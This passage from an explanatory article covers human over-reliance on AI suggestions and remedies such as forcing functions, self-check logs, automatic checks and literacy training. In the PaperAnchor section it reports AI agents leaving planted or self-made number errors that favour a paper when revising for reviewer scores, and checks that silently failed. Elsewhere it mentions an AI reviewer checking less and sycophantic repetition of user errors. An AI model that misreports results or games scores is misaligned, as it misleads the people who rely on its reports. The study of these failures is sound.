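On the meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of right choices by 0.66 standard deviations and cut the share of workers who followed the AI by 0.36 standard deviations. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad suggestions. The experiment found no significant differences between the three versions of forcing, so we can't tell from it whether deciding first works better than a simple delay.

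Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly worse on the meals the AI got right. Calculated from the averages, their accuracy on those meals was about 67%, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately. This difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI errs less than about a fifth of the time. That suggests forcing suits work in which accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

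People rated the forcing versions as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do on the meals the AI got wrong, so people's preference is a poor basis for choosing an arrangement. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

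In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave each of 214 participants a language model's plan and draft for a writing task. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither.

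The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental load. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose questions by what users prefer. Asking both questions didn't help more than asking one, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that combining them may be harmful.

### Withholding the AI's review

The version in which people decide first is easy to adapt for AI review. The software runs the review but hides the comments until the author submits a list of their own findings. Two earlier results support this design, though neither comes from authors checking their own work. Inspectors who couldn't see a partner's marks searched as hard as people working alone, and the developers studied by Tufano and colleagues mostly commented on the places where the AI had already commented. Tufano and colleagues note that an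 AI could also review code for its author before a human reviewer sees it, but they left the effects for later research.

Withholding the review works best when people have enough time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had a language model from the start with people who got it after working alone. With enough time, those who worked alone first consulted more documents while writing and could use the model to check their thinking. Under time pressure, people did better with the model from the start. Hiding a reviewer's comments at first may therefore do little for an author who is close to a deadline.

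People who judge first can also become attached to their judgment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who had formed a strong opinion of a long text seemed to override correct AI suggestions. On other items, an AI's flag led people to re-examine behaviour they would have dismissed as harmless and judge it correctly. A team could reduce this attachment by asking authors what problems they found and what they tested, but not whether the work is sound, so that they can accept another problem without contradicting themselves.

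### Recording the self-check

Even when the comments are hidden, an author can glance at the code and submit an empty list. The Personal Software Process, which Watts Humphrey developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, is stricter. Programmers log their time and every defect they find, and they review their own code against a personal checklist before running the compiler, which translates the code and reports some of its errors.

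One of the method's main measures, yield, is the share of defects that a programmer removes before the first compilation. If a programmer logs six defects during the self-check, and the compiler and later tests reveal four more that were there at the time, the yield is 60%. Yield measures the author's catch rate during ordinary work, without planted errors, but it leaves out defects that nobody ever finds. If the program also had five of those, the true catch rate would be 40%.

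Hayes and Over (1997), in *The Personal Software Process (PSP)*, analysed the records of 298 engineers who took courses in the method, which has engineers keep a log of their work. By the end, the typical engineer's code had about 60% fewer defects per line left to find in testing, and productivity had hardly changed. But the study had no comparison group, so the engineers may have improved through writing a series of small programs rather than through keeping the log.

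The engineers also collected the data themselves. *A Critical Analysis of PSP Data Quality* (Johnson and Disney, 1999) checked the records of ten students on 89 projects and found more than 1,500 errors. Correcting them significantly changed several results, including yield. *An Experiment Measuring the Effects of Personal Software Process (PSP) Training* (Prechelt and Unger, 2001) compared programmers who had taken the PSP course with others who had taken a different one. The PSP group made fewer trivial mistakes, but the benefits were smaller than the method's supporters expected, possibly because few of the programmers kept using the techniques once nobody required it.

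Software can now do much of the recording by saving the draft before the self-check, comparing it with the submitted version, and counting the author's fixes. The author would only have to note what they tested and what they found, which might take two minutes. The note could still become a formality, as Bainbridge warned operators' logs could.

### Checks that run without being asked

Programmers who stopped using Humphrey's method had to choose to check each time. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) compared this approach with a check that starts automatically, using AI agents that write research papers. While revising a paper, an agent may report an accuracy of 84.8% when the figure in the data is 81.8%. AI reviewers often notice such errors. When five numbers in a paper were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, but the paper's score fell by less than 3.5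 points out of 100. An agent that revises to raise its score therefore has little reason to fix them.

PaperAnchor requires the agent to write a "recipe" for each number it adds or changes, a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. The software reruns the recipe and accepts a number printed to d decimal places only if

|recipe's value − printed number| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

If the recipe gives 81.8421, a printed 81.8 passes and a printed 84.8 fails. The recipe must read original data that hasn't changed since the session began, and it can't contain the printed number, so the agent can't copy its own mistake into the check.

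Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers, up to six in each. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better than it was. After a review that also asked for new analyses, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent revised every paper under each of seven arrangements. The agent worked in steps called turns.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
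| Check offered in the prompt | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals (placebo) | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by a stronger model at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 by the auditor |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| Software fills in the number from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

All three automatic arrangements removed every planted error. When the agent had to decide whether to run the same check, the results were no better than with no check. Refusing faulty edits worked no better than sending a message and took more than twice as many turns.

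The placebo arrangement tested whether interruption alone was enough to reduce errors. An agent whose edit is refused might slow down and look again, much as a forcing function is meant to make a person do. The software refused edits to numbers at random, at about the same rate as the real check, and gave only a generic message. The agent left nearly as many errors as with no check. It evidently needed to be told which number was wrong and what the data gave.

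Even when the prompt told the agent not to weaken the paper's main results, the agent with the automatic check corrected every error that favoured the paper. When the check was only offered, the results depended on the model. A smaller Claude model left about one error in seven uncorrected and a larger one left none, though both took five to six times as many turns as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci didn't test those two models without any check, so the offer may have made no difference to them either.

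The check took under a second on five of the eight projects and about 80 seconds on the slowest. But agents that had to write recipes added only 10 to 13 new numbers per paper, compared with about 31 without that rule. On a sample of numbers from other papers that agents had revised, the check wrongly flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers and caught 14 of the 16 errors that people found. In both of the errors it missed, the recipe calculated the wrong quantity. For example, one recipe counted 14 data series where the sentence meant 12 distinct ones.

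None of this shows that the agents became better at checking their own work. They did have to state how they got each number, which is part of a self-check, but the software found the errors and supplied the right values. Nguyen and Bagci didn't later remove the check to see what the agents would do without it. The most likely interpretation is that the agents came to depend on the software instead of a reviewer.

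That may be a good trade for an agent, because it has no skill to lose while it works and the tool applies the same rule every time. The people around the agent face more risk. If they hear that software has checked the numbers, they may stop asking whether those are the right numbers to report.

The tool can also fail without anyone noticing. In early tests, one check timed out and did nothing, and another missed edits the agent made through a different program. Both failures looked the same as a pass. Nguyen and Bagci recommend logging every decision, and a team could also plant a wrong number occasionally to confirm the check is still running.

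### Comments without corrections, and help that fades

PaperAnchor gives the agent the correct value, but a person may learn more from a reviewer that only points to the problem. If an AI reviewer comments only that the tax on line 40 looks wrong, the programmer has to find the cause, which gives them practice and a chance to notice if the reviewer is mistaken. By contrast, most commercial AI writing tools let people accept all suggestions at once, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), so a person can apply twenty corrections without reading any of them.

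The evidence for withholding corrections is indirect. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which beginners stayed more engaged when they had to explain their reasoning before receiving AI-written code. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the AI gave a partial solution than when it gave no explanation, and least likely when it gave a complete solution. A complete solution may be easier to check because the person can follow every step. If a problem is hard to understand without seeing a fix, the reviewer could show one after the author has tried to fix the problem.

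A team could also reduce the help over time. The reviewer might at first mark the faulty line, later name only the function that contains it, and eventually give just the number of problems until the author has finished searching. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI reviewer. In Darvishi and colleagues' experiment, a checklist partly made up for the lost AI prompts, so a team should probably replace the help it removes with a checklist. The full review must still run before release, so that the author spends more time searching but no additional errors escape.

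### People and AI checking each other

Another way to keep people involved is to have a person and an AI check each other. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, October 2026) proposes this for scientific papers. In one track, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people judge the critique and score the paper. In the other, people write the critiques, and an AI infers a score from each one and checks whether the critique's claims have support. Neither track has access to the other's work until the area chair, a senior researcher, makes the decision.

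Wang and colleagues tried the arrangement on one paper that a conference had rejected, with four new human supervisors, one area chair and ChatGPT-5.1. The original reviewers had scored the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The four supervisors, who all read the same AI critique, gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored their scores. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, but only two had looked at the paper itself. The other two scored it from the AI's description alone, which is the habit the arrangement should prevent.

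The AI was more useful for checking the four original critiques. It flagged possible weaknesses in all of them, such as superficial or inaccurate claims. It also inferred a score of 6 from the critique whose writer had given a 3, a mismatch that an area chair would want to examine. When the AI scored and checked its own critique, it gave the paper an 8 and flagged nothing. These results come from one paper with no known right answer, so they don't show which judgments were correct.

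The time saved depends on how thoroughly people supervise. If an ordinary review takes four hours and supervising an AI critique takes one, replacing two of four ordinary reviews with supervised AI critiques cuts the total from 16 hours to 10. But if supervisors read the paper properly, each critique may take three hours to supervise, which raises the total to 14. The equivalent for authors would be to have the AI check the author's list of findings as well as the work, and to have the author judge each of the AI's comments with the work open.

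### Explanations, warnings and short training

An explanation meant to help people judge an AI's answer can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A comment that puts the relevant row of the tax table beside the faulty calculation would meet that condition, but a fluent paragraph about tax law probably wouldn't.

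Where an explanation comes from also affects how well people catch wrong answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged whether AI answers were right. Each had either the source document, passages that software had picked out, or supporting information from a language model. On wrong answers, people with the model's information scored 1.18 standard deviations lower than people with the document. The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, so people with the model's information must have done relatively well on right answers, probably because they accepted more answers of both kinds.

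Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a short text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it would make students less likely to rely on its wrong answers. Nineteen Estonian students in their last year of school spent about four minutes reading the text, and another 17 read only a general introduction. Both groups then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematics puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

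| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected right answers | 37% | 19% |
| Made the right choice overall | 57% | 63% |

The text made students significantly more likely to reject right answers. They also accepted fewer wrong answers, but that drop could be chance. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the study doesn't prove that such training is useless. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, which looks more like general suspicion than better judgment.

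Urging people to be suspicious can backfire in the same way. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which the AI's advice on classifying images got worse over time. Urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it.

Other training has done better. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments that reduced both kinds of mistake. One used a five-minute text, and the other, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), used reminders to verify a language model's answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy workshop improved middle-school students' judgment of a model's answers and modestly improved their performance on the task itself. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) trained people in AI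 literacy and prompt writing. The AI then repeated users' mistakes back to them less often, but it didn't stop. Training seems to help most when it teaches people something to do, such as keeping their own guess out of the prompt.

Paying people to be accurate may also work better than warning them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), monetary incentives made people consult and follow the AI less and improved their accuracy. The online workers who checked emissions figures didn't respond to a bonus, but the bonus was small.

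### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias, understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers still catch errors.

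The article was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those in recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An AI tool that reviews a billing program's code would probably fall outside both groups.

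*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers and so neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting where people use the system. The experiments on warnings also give reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since people who know about a bias can still show it. One paragraph of Article 14 requires more than awareness. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The word "separately" suggests a blinded review, though the article doesn't say whether the second person may see the first one's verdict.

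The Act's more general duty on AI literacy, in Article 4, already applies. The July amendment reworded it so that companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### A worked arrangement for a small team

Suppose four programmers maintain the billing program. Coding agents write most of the code, an AI reviewer comments on it, and the team releases 20 changes a week. The table shows one way to combine the arrangements, with assumed times averaged over all changes.

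| Step | Failure it addresses | Minutes of human time per change |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs the tests and recalculates sample bills after every edit, and sends the agent any failures | The agent has a check but doesn't run it | 0, after a day or two of setting up |
| The programmer checks the change for ten minutes and logs the findings before the AI's comments appear | Withheld effort, and comments that steer the search | 12 |
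| The AI reviewer, which has the client's request and the tax tables, points out problems without fixing them | Misunderstandings by the author, and corrections accepted unread | 5 |
| A colleague spends 20 minutes on the riskiest fifth of changes without seeing earlier findings | Errors that the author and the AI both miss | 4 |
| On every tenth change, the programmer searches for another 20 minutes before seeing any comments | Lost skill | 2 |
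| Once a quarter, someone spends a day planting errors and scoring the self-checks | A decline that nobody notices | 2 |

The arrangement takes a total of 25 minutes per change. The team already spends about five of those on the AI's comments, so the arrangement adds 20 minutes, or about an hour and 40 minutes a week for each programmer. The agents also need more computing. In Nguyen and Bagci's experiment, automatic messages increased the number of turns by about a fifth.

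The programmer's self-check takes more time than any other step, and it isn't worthwhile on every change. In the earlier model of how long to check, ten minutes of searching finds 86% of defects, and a defect that escapes takes 590 minutes more to deal with than one that is caught and repaired. If the reviewer catches 80% of defects and a change has a 20% chance of containing one, the self-check takes 12 minutes and saves about 20 on average. It saves more time than it takes when the chance of a defect is above about 12%, or above about 6% if the reviewer catches only 60% of defects. The team could therefore skip the self-check for a new button label and require it for anything that alters what customers pay.

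The agents' instructions shouldn't include the reviewer's catch rate, because an agent that knows the rate might check less. Lijo's AI reviewer checked less because of a flattering figure about the drafter.

Nobody has tested these steps together, and Ghosh and colleagues' result shows that two useful prompts may be no better than one. The team would do best to measure its authors' catch rate first, then add one step at a time, starting with the automatic checks because they take the least human time. If the rate hasn't improved after three months of the logged self-check, the programmers are probably filling in the log without searching, and the 12 minutes would be better spent having colleagues read more of the work.
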